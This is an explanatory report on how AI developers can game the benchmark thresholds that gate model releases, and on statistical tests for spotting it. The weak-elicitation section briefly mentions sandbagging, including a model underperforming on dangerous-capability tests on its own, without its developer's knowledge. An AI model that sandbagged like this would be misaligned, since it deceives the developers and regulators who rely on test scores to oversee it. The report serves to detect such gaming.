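# Gaming the benchmark thresholds that govern AI releases, and how to detect it

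## Release gates that depend on a test score

A release gate is a rule that makes the release of an AI model, or a condition of its release, depend on a test result. A few AI companies have set numerical gates for themselves, and China has one for chatbots and similar services that open to the public. The threshold, written *c*, is the score at which the verdict changes. Usually the developer runs the test, chooses its settings and trains the model being tested. A company that faces months of delay if the score falls on the wrong side of *c* therefore has both a reason to shift the score and the means to do it. Researchers have studied the same situation in school exams, car tests and drug trials, where results sometimes cluster just past the threshold, and have built statistical tests to detect this clustering. Whether those tests can work on AI scores depends on what the scores are and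 how strictly the release decision follows them.

### Scores and sampling error

A benchmark is a standardised test that scores what a model can do, so that people can compare models with one another and over time. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, gives roughly this definition. LiveCodeBench, a typical benchmark, has 1,055 competitive programming problems in Stanford AIMS Lab's *LiveCodeBench* listing. The model writes a program for each problem, and the grader runs it on the problem's test cases and records 1 if the output is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model's score is the share of problems it gets right.

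Those 1,055 problems stand in for a much larger range of problems that the testers could have used. With another set of equal difficulty, the same model would get a slightly different score. This variation is the sampling error. Suppose the model would solve a share *p* of the whole range, and the tester draws *n* items at random. Each item then has variance *p*(1−*p*), the average of *n* independent items has variance *p*(1−*p*)/*n*, and the standard error, the typical distance between the score and *p*, is the square root of that:

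standard error = √( *p*(1−*p*) / *n* )

For a model with *p* = 0.5 and a test of *n* = 1,000 items, the standard error is 0.0158, or about 1.6 percentage points. Roughly 95% of scores fall within two standard errors of *p*, so this model will usually score between 47% and 53%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

The formula accounts only for random variation in which items are selected. It understates the true error when some items are near-duplicates, because they carry less information than their number suggests. It also omits the changes in score that a different prompt, different tools or a different number of attempts can cause. Even so, it shows that a model whose true rate is exactly *c* will pass about half the time without cheating, and that a model one point below *c* will often pass too.

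### Standard gates and capability triggers

A release gate can be a standard gate or a capability trigger. A model passes a standard gate by doing well, for example by lying or assisting with harm rarely enough. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, quotes a rule from the AI company xAI that a model's rate of lying on an honesty benchmark must be below 50%. With a capability trigger, a high score on a dangerous ability leads to added safeguards, delay or review. A test of skill at breaking into computer networks might serve as one.

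At a standard gate, the developer gains if the model looks better than it is, and can achieve this by training on questions like those in the test or by picking favourable settings. At a capability trigger, the developer gains if the model looks weaker than it is. The score there depends on elicitation, which is the prompts, tools, training and attempts that testers use to bring out what a model can do. METR warns that an evaluation may seriously underestimate a model without a dedicated elicitation effort. A developer can therefore keep a score down by stopping elicitation early, and an outsider will find it hard to tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or too little elicitation.

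A standard gate can have its passing scores above or below the threshold *c*, so direction alone doesn't distinguish it from a capability trigger. For example, passing scores are below *c* for a standard gate that counts lies and above *c* for one that counts proper refusals. The "pass side" is the side of the threshold that lets the developer proceed without added conditions.

### China's standard for generative AI services

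The most detailed numerical gate comes from China. In February 2024 TC260, a national standards committee for cybersecurity, published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024). A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed and took effect on 1 November 2025. It appears in English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025). Both documents list 31 safety risks, including incitement to subvert state power, discrimination and the disclosure of trade secrets, and set the same pass rates for a model's answers.

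| What the tester counts | Minimum sample | Required rate | Pass side | Standard error at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of all 31 risks | 1,000 questions | at least 90% | above | 0.9 points |
| Refusals of questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | at least 95% | above | 1.3 points |
| Refusals of questions the model should answer | 300 questions | at most 5% | below | 1.3 points |

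Together, the last two rows prevent a developer from passing by making the model refuse questions indiscriminately. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the questions it should refuse but fail badly on the others, which include ordinary questions about Chinese history, culture, gender and health.

The developer still controls nearly everything else about the test. Under the 2024 document, the service provider may run the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. In *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer for the newsletter ChinaTalk, the pseudonymous contributor Bit Wise writes that, according to industry insiders, essentially nobody hired one. The provider also writes the questions, which must include a bank of at least 2,000 on the 31 risks and two banks of at least 500 each on refusals. It must update the banks monthly and draw the test samples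 from them at random. At least three responsible people, including the company's legal representative, sign an in-house report, which goes to the authorities when the company files for registration.

One safe-training measure in the 2025 standard is to build a bank of risky test questions, use it to optimise the model, and then test again. Neither this clause nor the test method requires the provider to keep that bank separate from the banks used for the official score, so a company could tune its model on the official test questions and still be following the standard's advice.

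The table makes the numbers look more clearly binding than they are. Under the 2024 version, a provider that missed a requirement could explain why, describe its plan for meeting it, and report that it met the requirements "partially". The 2025 test method is stricter as written, since a single missed rate makes the model's output safety "non-compliant". But that method is in an appendix marked "for reference", and only the 90% rate also appears as a requirement in the main text. The whole standard is also a recommended one, which Bit Wise took to mean that it had no legal force of its own but might become binding in practice.

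A failed test blocks the public launch. Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* describes the procedure, drawing on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024. Before launching a public-facing product, a company gives the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, accounts to test the model. The company may then train the model further, over several rounds, until the regulator is satisfied. One lawyer said that it is not really possible to fail, because a company that does not pass adjusts its model and tries again. A developer quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* failed on the first attempt, for reasons that were never very clear, and passed on the second, after a process that took months.

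A model faces two tests, the company's own and the regulator's, and the second may be tougher. NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells compliance services, reported that provincial regulators often want higher scores than the published ones, and it advised developers to show refusal rates of at least 97% where the standard requires 95%. Sampling error is another reason to aim above the threshold. On 300 questions, a model with a true refusal rate of 97% will score at least 95% in about 98% of draws, while a model with a true rate of 94%, which should fail, will do so in about 28%. TelecomLive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, described agencies that work like exam tutors, helping companies train their chatbots for the test.

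Gaming of this gate is hard to detect from the outside because the government does not publish the failures. Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) reports the number of services that had completed filing by 31 March 2025, up from the 190 that Bit Wise counted for August 2024. Both figures include only services that passed, and a list of those services cannot show whether their scores cluster just above the passing mark.

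### Magic's coding trigger

Magic, a company that builds AI models for programming, set a numerical capability trigger in its AGI Readiness Policy. In the clause METR quotes, the trigger is a score above 50% on LiveCodeBench at the end of a training run, so a model passes by scoring below 50%. Once a model exceeds the threshold, Magic must add a full system of dangerous-capability tests and planned safeguards to the policy before it develops the model much further or releases it to the public. If adequate tests are not ready by then, Magic must halt development until they are.

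Magic is concerned about cyberattacks, automated AI research, models that copy themselves and survive on their own, and help with biological weapons. The contest programming benchmark doesn't measure any of these directly. It serves as an inexpensive early warning, on the assumption that a model too weak to solve half the problems is also too weak to be dangerous. METR's template for companies well behind the leading models takes the same approach, starting with low-cost evaluations and moving to thorough ones once a model gets near the frontier.

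On 1,055 problems, the standard error at 50% is about 1.5 points, so chance can determine whether a model within a point or so of the threshold crosses it. The testers' effort could affect the outcome over a wider range of scores. METR found commitments to full elicitation in seven of the twelve company policies it compared, but not in Magic's. This gap matters because Magic's policy is triggered only if the company's own testers get a high score out of the model.

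The exact position of the threshold now hardly matters for a strong model. In June 2026 Microsoft AI (2026) reported 87.7% on version 6 of LiveCodeBench for MAI-Thinking-1, a model it ranked among the strongest of similar size. Slightly careless prompting could not bring such a model under 50%. The developer would have to sabotage the test, and the model's other published scores would reveal the manipulation. Gaming is useful for models near the threshold, and leading models may be near a fixed threshold on a public benchmark for only a short time.

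### Mechanical and advisory gates

Magic's trigger is a mechanical gate, meaning that the score alone determines the outcome. At an advisory gate, people weigh the score and may release a model that scored badly or hold back one that scored well. A gate can also combine the two. Magic's 50% threshold is mechanical, but whether the tests it calls for are "adequate" is a matter of opinion. The pass rates in China's 2025 test method are also mechanical, but the regulator's decision on a launch is not.

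As of late 2026, the main Western developers mostly use advisory gates. METR singled out xAI and Magic as exceptions because they rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks. OpenAI defines its thresholds in words rather than test scores. For example, a model reaches the "High" level for biology if it gives meaningful help to novices who want to create a known biological threat. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of internal leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said this framework was still the foundation of its approach.

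Anthropic has also moved away from automatic triggers. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of its policy matched capability levels with required safeguards and promised a pause if the safeguards were not ready. The company overhauled the policy in February 2026, and the version in force from July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is organised around written Risk Reports with provisions for external review. Google DeepMind's framework, as quoted by METR in December 2025, leaves it to an internal governance body to judge whether the case for a model's safety is adequate. Microsoft chose qualitative thresholds for their flexibility, and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* defines thresholds by the catastrophic outcomes a model might cause.

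There are decent reasons to make a gate advisory. A benchmark is a poor proxy for bioweapons risk, so a rule that depends only on the score will sometimes block safe models and sometimes release dangerous ones. An advisory gate also gives developers less reason to push a score from just below *c* to just above it, since crossing *c* need not change the verdict. But if a company hasn't published a numerical threshold, outsiders can't check whether its scores bunch beside it, and a company that wants a particular verdict can change its interpretation of the score and leave the score alone. It can also rewrite the rule. Anthropic revised one of its thresholds in May 2026, in the fourth version of its policy in about three months. That isn't evidence of gaming, and a developer should revise its policy as it learns about a new risk, but a statistical test on scores would not detect a threshold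 that was moved to suit a model.

Advisory frameworks still use numeric thresholds, mostly for initial screening. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, presumes that a model is below its danger thresholds if the model scores lower on relevant open benchmarks than an outside model that evaluators have already found to be safely below them. The Frontier Model Forum describes such comparisons as common practice, especially for models behind the frontier. Here *c* is the other model's score, and a model passes by scoring below it. A model that passes can skip the deeper tests, so the experts whose judgement is supposed to make the gate advisory may have little evidence beyond the benchmark scores.

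## Ways of moving a score, and which of them count as gaming

Suppose a developer trains its model to lie less, and the model's score on an honesty test improves. A release threshold is meant to encourage this kind of improvement. Another developer trains its model on the test's own questions and gets the same improvement, but the model lies to its users as often as before. The published scores look identical, so a definition of gaming has to compare the score with something besides the threshold.

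### Three quantities and a criterion

A gate exists to protect some property of the model that nobody can observe directly, such as honesty or the inability to help with a cyberattack. The latent score, *R**, is the score the model would have received if there were no threshold. The reported score, *R*, is the one the developer publishes or submits to the gate.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model a benchmark score as a sum:

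score = latent quality + systematic bias + noise

The noise is random error, such as the sampling error of a finite test. The bias is anything that predictably separates the score from the quality, including contamination (test items in the training data) and deliberate tuning to the benchmark. This model of the score has no threshold. Adding one splits the bias into a part that would exist anyway and a part that the threshold causes, and *R* − *R** captures only the second part. A company that trains on test questions to look good in its advertising inflates both *R* and *R**, so the difference could be zero even when both are far from the true quality.

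Since *R** is as unobservable as the property itself, a usable criterion needs a substitute. One candidate is a held-out test, made of fresh items that measure the same property and that the developer has neither seen nor tuned on. A working criterion is then that a change is gaming to the extent that it moves the reported score without a matching change on a held-out test of the same property. If *H* is the held-out score on the same scale, and a move towards the pass side counts as positive,

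gaming = change in *R* − change in *H*

A change that raises *R* by 5 points and *H* by 3 is therefore 3 points of improvement and 2 points of gaming. "Gaming" usually implies intent, but this criterion doesn't require it. A developer that accidentally collected the test questions from the web has still submitted a score that overstates its model's ability.

The criterion has two limits. The first is sampling error. At a score of 50%, a test of 1,000 items has a standard error of 1.6 points, so the difference between scores on two such tests has a standard error of about 2.2 points. For a single model, a gap of less than about 4.5 points could easily be due to chance. The second limit is that a fresh test built like the old one has the same faults. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 studies, cites evidence that scores on safety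 benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability. On such a benchmark, a model could become more capable but no safer, and *R* and *H* would rise together, so the criterion would not reveal that the benchmark was failing to measure safety.

A developer can get a better verdict in roughly seven ways: train on the test, choose favourable settings, select the best of several results, make only a weak attempt to elicit the model's capabilities, swap the test, move the threshold or exempt the model. Much of the public evidence comes from leaderboards, where companies compete for rank and don't have to meet a fixed threshold. This evidence shows that some of these methods work and that companies have used them, but not how often companies use them when a release depends on a threshold.

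### Training on the test

A model can raise its score by repeating answers it saw in training. SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can repair real software, was the standard benchmark of its kind for 18 months. *CODEREVIEWBENCH* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) reports that it lost that status in February 2026, after leading models were found to reproduce the reference solutions word for word from their training data. This is good evidence of contamination but not of intent, because the benchmark used public code, which a developer could easily have collected along with everything else on the web.

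Close copies of the items can work nearly as well. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Chatbot Arena, a website where users type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete there. The team trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model that differed only in how much of the training data came from the Arena. They then ran each version on ArenaHard, 500 prompts from Arena users, and had another model judge its answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

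| Share of training data from the Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on ArenaHard more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, fell slightly. MMLU doesn't measure what the Arena measures, so it isn't a held-out test of the same property, and the drop doesn't show that the whole gain was gaming. Whether the gain counts as gaming depends on which property the test is meant to measure. If that property is writing answers that Arena users like, ArenaHard is close to a held-out test and the improvement was mostly real. If it is general usefulness, the MMLU result suggests that much of the improvement was not real.

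Arena prompts that are supposed to be new may be repeats. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 came back word for word in January 2025, so a developer who had the December prompts already had some of the January ones.

China's pass rates raise the same problem in regulation, since a provider can tune its model on the official test questions. The model might learn to avoid discrimination in general, or it might just learn several thousand acceptable answers. Its official score would be high either way, and only testing it on questions written by somebody else could show which it had learned.

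It can also be hard to establish whether a developer has seen the items. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes the case of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems built by the research company Epoch AI. OpenAI paid for the benchmark, and neither company disclosed this until OpenAI announced its o3 model with a striking FrontierMath score. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally. This is not evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement, but a verbal promise between a test's maker and its funder gives outsiders little reason to treat the test as held out.

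### Prompts, tools and graders

A developer can also leave the model alone and change the test's instructions, tools, number of attempts or grading program. Grading alone can change a score considerably. In April 2025 Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks other companies' models, changed its grader to accept multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A". The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the company's overall index rose from 36 to 43 for Meta's Llama 4 Scout and from 49 to 50 for Llama 4 Maverick, although neither model had changed.

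This wasn't gaming. An outside evaluator made the change, and the old grader had apparently been rejecting correct answers because of their wording. The fix would also have raised Scout's score on fresh questions.

But if a developer adopts a grader that accepts vague answers, and the held-out test uses the same grader, *R* and *H* rise together and the calculation finds no gaming. The held-out test therefore needs settings that someone other than the developer has chosen to suit the property being measured. The same applies to tools. A score obtained with web search is fair only if the product has web search, because otherwise it measures a different system.

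### The arithmetic of best-of-*k* selection

In best-of-*k* selection, a developer runs *k* tests or model variants and reports the most favourable result. The developer needs no access to the questions and can obtain every score honestly.

The table assumes *k* equally good variants, each scoring the same true value plus independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. A single score is too high about as often as it is too low, but the highest of several is usually too high. The expected excess depends only on *k* and σ, and is 0.56σ for two variants and 1.54σ for ten. The table uses σ = 1.6 points, roughly the standard error of a 1,000-item test at a score of 50%. Its last column gives the chance that at least one variant passes when their true value is one standard error below the threshold, which a score must exceed to pass.

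| Variants (*k*) | Expected gain | Gain in points | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.56σ | 0.9 | 29% |
| 5 | 1.16σ | 1.9 | 58% |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 2.5 | 82% |
| 27 | 2.00σ | 3.2 | 99% |

This modest gain in points is enough that a model that should usually fail will usually pass if its developer has ten independent tries. The whole gain counts as gaming under the criterion, because on a fresh test the winning variant would on average fall back to the true value it shares with the other variants.

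Real variants differ in quality as well as luck. If their true scores have a standard deviation of τ and measurement noise has a standard deviation of σ, the expected gain from picking the best of ten grows to 1.54√(σ² + τ²). A share τ²/(σ² + τ²) of that gain is real and would reappear on a held-out test. With σ and τ both at 1.6 points, the developer gains about 3.5 points, half from improvement and half from gaming. Choosing the best of several candidates is ordinary engineering, but reporting the winning score as though it were the only one is gaming.

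Assuming independence overstates the gain from selecting the best variant, because variants built from one base model tend to fail on the same questions. If their scores correlate at ρ, the variants share part of their luck, and selection can exploit only the rest. The expected gain is then √(1 − ρ) times what it would be under independence.

The same correction applies when a developer keeps one model and redraws the questions. In China's refusal test, a model with a true rate of 94% has a 28% chance of passing on one try, and five tries on entirely new questions would raise that to about 81%. But two random samples of 300 from the minimum bank of 500 share 180 questions on average, so their scores correlate at about 0.6. Five draws from that bank would give the model a chance of just under 60%, still about double its chance with one draw.

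### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

The best-known evidence of large-scale selection comes from Singh and colleagues, who examined about two million Arena comparisons covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that the Arena let some companies test many variants privately and publish the score of only one. They identified 27 private variants that Meta tested between January and March 2025, just before the release of Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested in the same period. Meta's total was 43 including the Arena's separate image leaderboard. They found none from academic laboratories.

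The researchers then tested this themselves by entering two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B in the Arena under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The Arena's margins of error were about 21 points either way. If those are the usual 95% intervals, the standard error (σ) of each score is about 11 points, and two copies of one model should differ by about 12 on average. A gap of 17 is therefore ordinary chance variation, which best-of-*k* selection exploits. In another trial, two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. That 38-point gap is harder to attribute to luck, so some of it probably reflected a real difference between the versions.

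Both trials were small, and the paper's simulations are of limited help because the reported gains are hard to reconcile. The summary gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from testing 20, and both can't be right for the same set-up. The researchers also couldn't see the scores of Meta's private variants, so nobody outside Meta and the Arena can say how much Meta's 27 tries raised its score.

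### How much hidden selection a result can survive

In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (September 2026), Yang and Chen show how an outsider who doesn't know how many variants a developer tried can calculate how many it could have tried before its published lead over a rival stopped being statistically significant. The answer depends on how strongly the hidden variants' scores correlate, which is also unknown, so the method produces a curve showing the largest number of variants at which the lead remains significant for each assumed minimum correlation.

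The calculation assumes that every hidden variant is exactly as good as the rival, because if none is better, this is the case in which chance is most likely to produce a big lead. It then finds how often the best of *k* correlated scores would lead by at least the published margin. If that happens no more than 5% of the time, the lead is still statistically significant after allowing for *k* variants.

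Yang and Chen applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by their average score on six benchmarks. They took 394 cases in which a model was ranked directly above one from another provider. In 391 of them, the lead was too small to be statistically significant even if the developer had tried only one variant. Sampling error alone, without any selection among variants, can therefore account for most differences between neighbouring ranks.

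Only three claims remained, and the method certified none of them when assuming 27 hidden variants (the number documented for Meta on the Arena) and a correlation of at least 0.56 between the variants' scores. Two failed, and the third was outside the range where the model applies, though a cruder correction still supported it. With 27 variants, the top-ranked model's lead would hold only if that correlation were at least 0.69, or 0.85 after allowing for uncertainty in the other inputs. On a later version of the leaderboard, one claim near the top held under every adjustment. Hidden selection can therefore matter even for a result that looks solid, unless the margin is large enough.

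Yang and Chen measured the correlation among five variants of the open model Qwen2.5. It was 0.90 when they pooled all the questions, but only 0.46 for the average score that determines the ranking. That average gave equal weight to MMLU, with 14,042 questions, and GSM8K, a mathematics test with 1,319. GSM8K contributed 91% of the sampling variance, and the variants agreed much less on it. When Yang and Chen resampled MMLU by whole subjects instead of single questions, the correlation rose to 0.92. In the earlier example of ten equally good variants, a correlation of 0.46 would reduce the expected gain from 2.5 points to 1.8, and one of 0.92 would reduce it to 0.7, so an auditor who assumes the wrong correlation can misestimate the gain by more than a factor of two.

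At a release gate, a model's score is compared with the threshold *c* instead of with the rival model's score. A developer with a single try needs to score about 1.6 standard errors past *c* to show at the 5% level that its model truly passes. With 27 independent tries, it needs about 2.9 standard errors, which raises the margin on the 1,000-item test from 2.6 points to 4.6.

These figures assume that the developer fixed its variants in advance. A developer that works adaptively, using earlier scores to build each new variant, can inflate its score more. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies this problem in machine learning competitions. For variants fixed in advance, the largest error grows at most with √(log *k*). On an ordinary leaderboard that returns every score, a team that exploits the feedback can make the error grow with √*k*. Going from 10 tries to 1,000 multiplies √(log *k*)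 by 1.7 and √*k* by 10. That is a worst case, and Blum and Hardt found little overfitting in submissions to a real competition. Still, a developer that retrains after every failed test is closer to the adaptive case, which Yang and Chen exclude from their guarantees.

### The Llama 4 arena variant

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of the Maverick model, which put that version in second place. LMArena, which operates the Arena, then added the version of Maverick that people could download, and it ranked 32nd. The two versions were plainly not interchangeable, though the drop in rank exaggerates the difference in quality because many models had nearly equal scores.

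The experimental version wrote longer answers with more formatting and many emoticons. The Decoder reported that this version fell from second to fifth when LMArena adjusted for style. LMArena said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that the version was customised for human preference. LMArena also updated its policies.

Meta had a partial defence, since no rule specifically forbade customised versions and it had put "Experimental" in the model's name, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out. But Meta had not said that the result didn't apply to the freely available model. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained on test sets. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different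 models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. The two statements are compatible, because a company can use different models for different benchmarks without training on any test questions.

The criterion also misses cases like this one. The experimental Maverick pleased Arena voters and would presumably have pleased them on fresh prompts too, so a held-out test of that model would find nothing wrong. Only a test of the released model would reveal the mismatch. For a gate, *H* therefore has to be the score of the system that people will use, on fresh items, under settings that the developer did not choose to suit the result.

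### Weak elicitation

Testers who want a low score at a capability trigger can leave out tools, use a careless prompt, skip the extra training that would bring out a skill, or allow only one attempt per task. The number of attempts alone can determine whether a model reaches the trigger. A model with a 20% chance of solving a task on one attempt has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten, if the attempts are independent. The higher figure better reflects what a hacker who can retry freely could do with the model.

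A developer could go further and train the model to underperform on tests, a practice known as sandbagging. Eriksson and colleagues cite research showing that developers can do this. A model that underperforms on its own, without its developer's knowledge, is a different problem because the developer may be the one misled.

Fresh questions don't protect against weak elicitation. A careless prompt lowers the score on new questions as much as on old ones, so *R* and *H* fall together. The comparison works only if the people running the held-out test make their own serious effort at elicitation.

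How much effort a developer should put into elicitation is a matter of judgement. Elicitation costs money and can always be taken further, and a developer that stops after a reasonable effort hasn't gamed the test. It helps to compare that effort with what the same company does when it wants a high score. If it gives a model tools and ten attempts on the coding benchmark in its launch announcement, but only one attempt without tools on the hacking test, a low hacking score deserves little weight.

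### Changing the test, the threshold or the model's status

A developer with a choice of tests can report the one that suits it, which amounts to best-of-*k* selection across benchmarks. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examines the benchmarks that 11 developers featured in announcements of 139 models during 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks it found, 63.2% were used by only one developer and 38.5% appeared in only one release. Companies can advertise what they like in announcements, and the study excluded the more technical safety documents, so the figures show how many tests are available but are not direct evidence about release thresholds.

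A gate that specifies its benchmark, as Magic's does, mostly prevents this. G42's comparison on "relevant" open benchmarks still allows it, because someone has to decide which benchmarks are relevant. Even a benchmark's name can be ambiguous if the benchmark changes over time. Baack and colleagues had to use release dates to work out which edition of LiveCodeBench some announcements referred to.

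Swapping a test can also be honest. Once models could recite the solutions to SWE-bench Verified, a developer that kept using it would have reported a worse measurement than one that switched. By the criterion, a swap is suspect if the new test gives the model a higher score than a held-out test of the same property would, and harmless or better if it brings the reported score closer to the held-out score.

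Moving the threshold doesn't change *R* or *H*, so the formula gives zero even if the move is cynical. Judging the move therefore requires looking at the developer's reason and timing. A developer that raises *c* because new research shows the old value was too cautious should be willing to raise it whether its latest model has passed or failed. That reason is easier to believe if the developer decided before it had the score. Where *c* is the score of a reference model, as at G42, the developer can also raise it less visibly by choosing the strongest of the models that evaluators have found safe.

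A developer can avoid the score altogether by exempting the model. It might call a release a preview, treat a substantially retrained model as a minor update, or keep the model inside the company if the gate covers only public launches. Llama 4's launch had a similar effect, because the downloadable Maverick had no Arena score at the time and the score in the announcement belonged to another model. Exemptions are sometimes reasonable, since retesting a model after every trivial change would waste effort. But the developer usually decides which changes are trivial, and an exempt model has no reported score to compare with other results.

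### Three hard cases

A developer might honestly train its model to lie less, test it every week, and stop as soon as the score clears the threshold. In the developer's favour, the training works, and a held-out test would confirm it. Regulators set thresholds to get companies to do this much, and nothing obliges a company to keep improving a model that has passed. The scores of such companies could therefore cluster just past the threshold without any deception.

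Test scores are noisy, so a developer that tests a model every week and stops training once it reaches the threshold *c* is more likely to stop in a lucky week than an unlucky one. The final score therefore tends to be a little too high. If the model's true score had stalled one standard error short of *c*, ten weekly tests with independent errors would still have an 82% chance of producing at least one pass. It is sensible to split the gain into the improvement that shows up on fresh items, which is honest, and the part that came from luck, which is gaming under the report's criterion even if nobody intended it.

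The next developer adds a system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before every conversation, telling the model to admit when it is unsure. Its honesty score improves. If the product includes the same prompt, users benefit, and the improvement seems as genuine as one made by changing the model's weights. But a prompt is much easier to remove than training, and the developer can delete it the week after the test. Outside programmers who build on the model may never use it. The prompt might also be tailored to the format of the test questions, so that it has no effect in a normal conversation. xAI's honesty tests raise this question in practice. A fair comparison would run a held-out test on each version that people use, including any version without the prompt. A developer that reports only the score with the prompt has gamed the gate for everyone who uses the model without it.

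Retesting after fixing a real bug, such as a grader that rejects correct answers, makes the score more accurate. Refusing the retest would punish a model for a programming error. But developers have much more reason to look for bugs after a fail than after a pass. Suppose one test in ten has a bug that lowers the score by 3 points, and another one in ten has a bug that raises it by 3. A developer that checks every test removes both kinds. If it checks only failed tests, it catches many of the bugs that hurt it and few of the ones that help, so its average reported score could end up as much as 0.3 points too high, even though each repair was legitimate.

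The retest itself adds a bigger bias. A model whose true score is exactly *c* passes half the time, but it passes three times in four if it gets one retest after a failure, whether or not the bug affected the first result. Whether retesting counts as gaming therefore depends on the developer's rule for when to retest, which is hard to infer from a single repair. A company that investigates only its failures is gaming, even when every bug it finds is real, but a company that looks for errors just as hard after a pass and accepts the new score when it is worse is not.

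## Why a threshold makes scores pile up beside it

A developer that retests only after a fail, or stops training in the first week its model passes, is responding to which side of the threshold its score falls on. If many developers do this, too few scores end up just short of *c* and too many just past it. A simple model from economics explains why this happens and how far from the threshold the effect should reach.

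### The payoff model

Ishihara and Sawada (2020), in *Manipulation-Robust Regression Discontinuity Designs*, describe a teacher who can raise a student's exam score. The teacher benefits if the student passes but pays a cost for every point added. The same set-up fits a developer and a release gate. Passing is worth β to the developer, and each point by which it moves the score costs κ. Starting from the latent score *R**, the developer picks the reported score *R* that maximises

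β·1{*R* ≥ *c*} − κ|*R* − *R**|

The term 1{*R* ≥ *c*} equals 1 if the score passes and 0 if it fails. Passing scores here are at or above *c*.

If the latent score already passes, the developer gets β for nothing, and any change would only cost money, so it reports *R**. If the latent score falls short, the developer has two sensible choices. It can leave the score alone and get 0, or move it to exactly *c* and get β − κ(*c* − *R**). A smaller move would cost something without earning a pass, and a larger one would cost more without earning anything extra. The developer therefore moves the score when β is at least κ(*c* − *R**), which means when

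*c* − *R** ≤ β/κ

The ratio β/κ is the largest shortfall worth fixing. With β = 10, κ = 2 and a threshold of 50, it is 5 points.

| Latent score | Cost of reaching 50 | Payoff from moving | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | none needed | none | 52 |
| 49 | 2 | 8 | 50 |
| 46 | 8 | 2 | 50 |
| 45 | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| 44 | 12 | −2 | 44 |

The developer at 45 breaks even, and the formula counts it as moving.

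If several hundred AI models have latent scores spread evenly from 40 to 60, with 20 models in each one-point band, a histogram of those scores is flat. After the developers respond to the threshold, the bars below 45 are unchanged and the next five are empty. The 100 models from those five bands have moved to the band at 50, which already held 20, creating a spike of 120. The bars above the spike are still flat. At a gate where passing scores are below the threshold, such as Magic's coding trigger, the pattern is reversed, with the spike at 50% and the gap just above it.

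Developers won't all have the same stakes, which blurs the lower edge of the gap. If half of them have β = 10 and the other half β = 4, the second group fixes only shortfalls of up to 2 points. The histogram is then empty from 48 to 50 and half full from 45 to 48, and the spike gains 70 models instead of 100.

Ishihara and Sawada attribute the spike to precise control, meaning that developers can place the score exactly where they want it, and the gap to a precise decision, meaning that developers intervene only when the latent score fails. Noise in the reported score can therefore flatten the spike while leaving a shortage of failing scores.

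The size of the spike alone isn't enough to calculate β/κ. A hundred extra models at 50 could have come from a 5-point range with 20 models per point or from a 10-point range with 10 per point. *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity* (Blomquist, Newey and colleagues, 2017) makes the general point that the amount of bunching isn't enough to determine how strongly people respond to taxes.

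### Notches and kinks

The gap and spike arise because the developer's obligations jump at the threshold. Economists call a jump like this a notch. *Buenas notches* (Slemrod, 2013) gives the example of an American tax credit for retirement savings. A married couple with an income of $30,000 received a credit of 50% on up to $2,000 of savings, while a couple with $30,001 received 20%, so one more dollar of income could cost a couple $600.

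At a kink, the obligation starts to grow faster but doesn't jump. Ordinary income tax brackets work this way. A taxpayer who crosses from a 15% bracket into a 28% bracket pays the higher rate only on income above the threshold, so the first dollar above it is taxed 13 cents more than the dollar before it.

A release gate could have a kink instead of a notch. Each point of shortfall might require extra testing that costs the developer 0.5, up to a maximum of 10 for a shortfall of 20 points. If moving the score still costs 2 per point, no developer will pay 2 to save 0.5, and the histogram stays flat. At a notch with the same maximum of 10, a developer one point short pays 2 and saves 10. The saving per point at the notch is 10 divided by the shortfall, so it grows without limit as the score approaches *c*, while at the kink it stays at 0.5.

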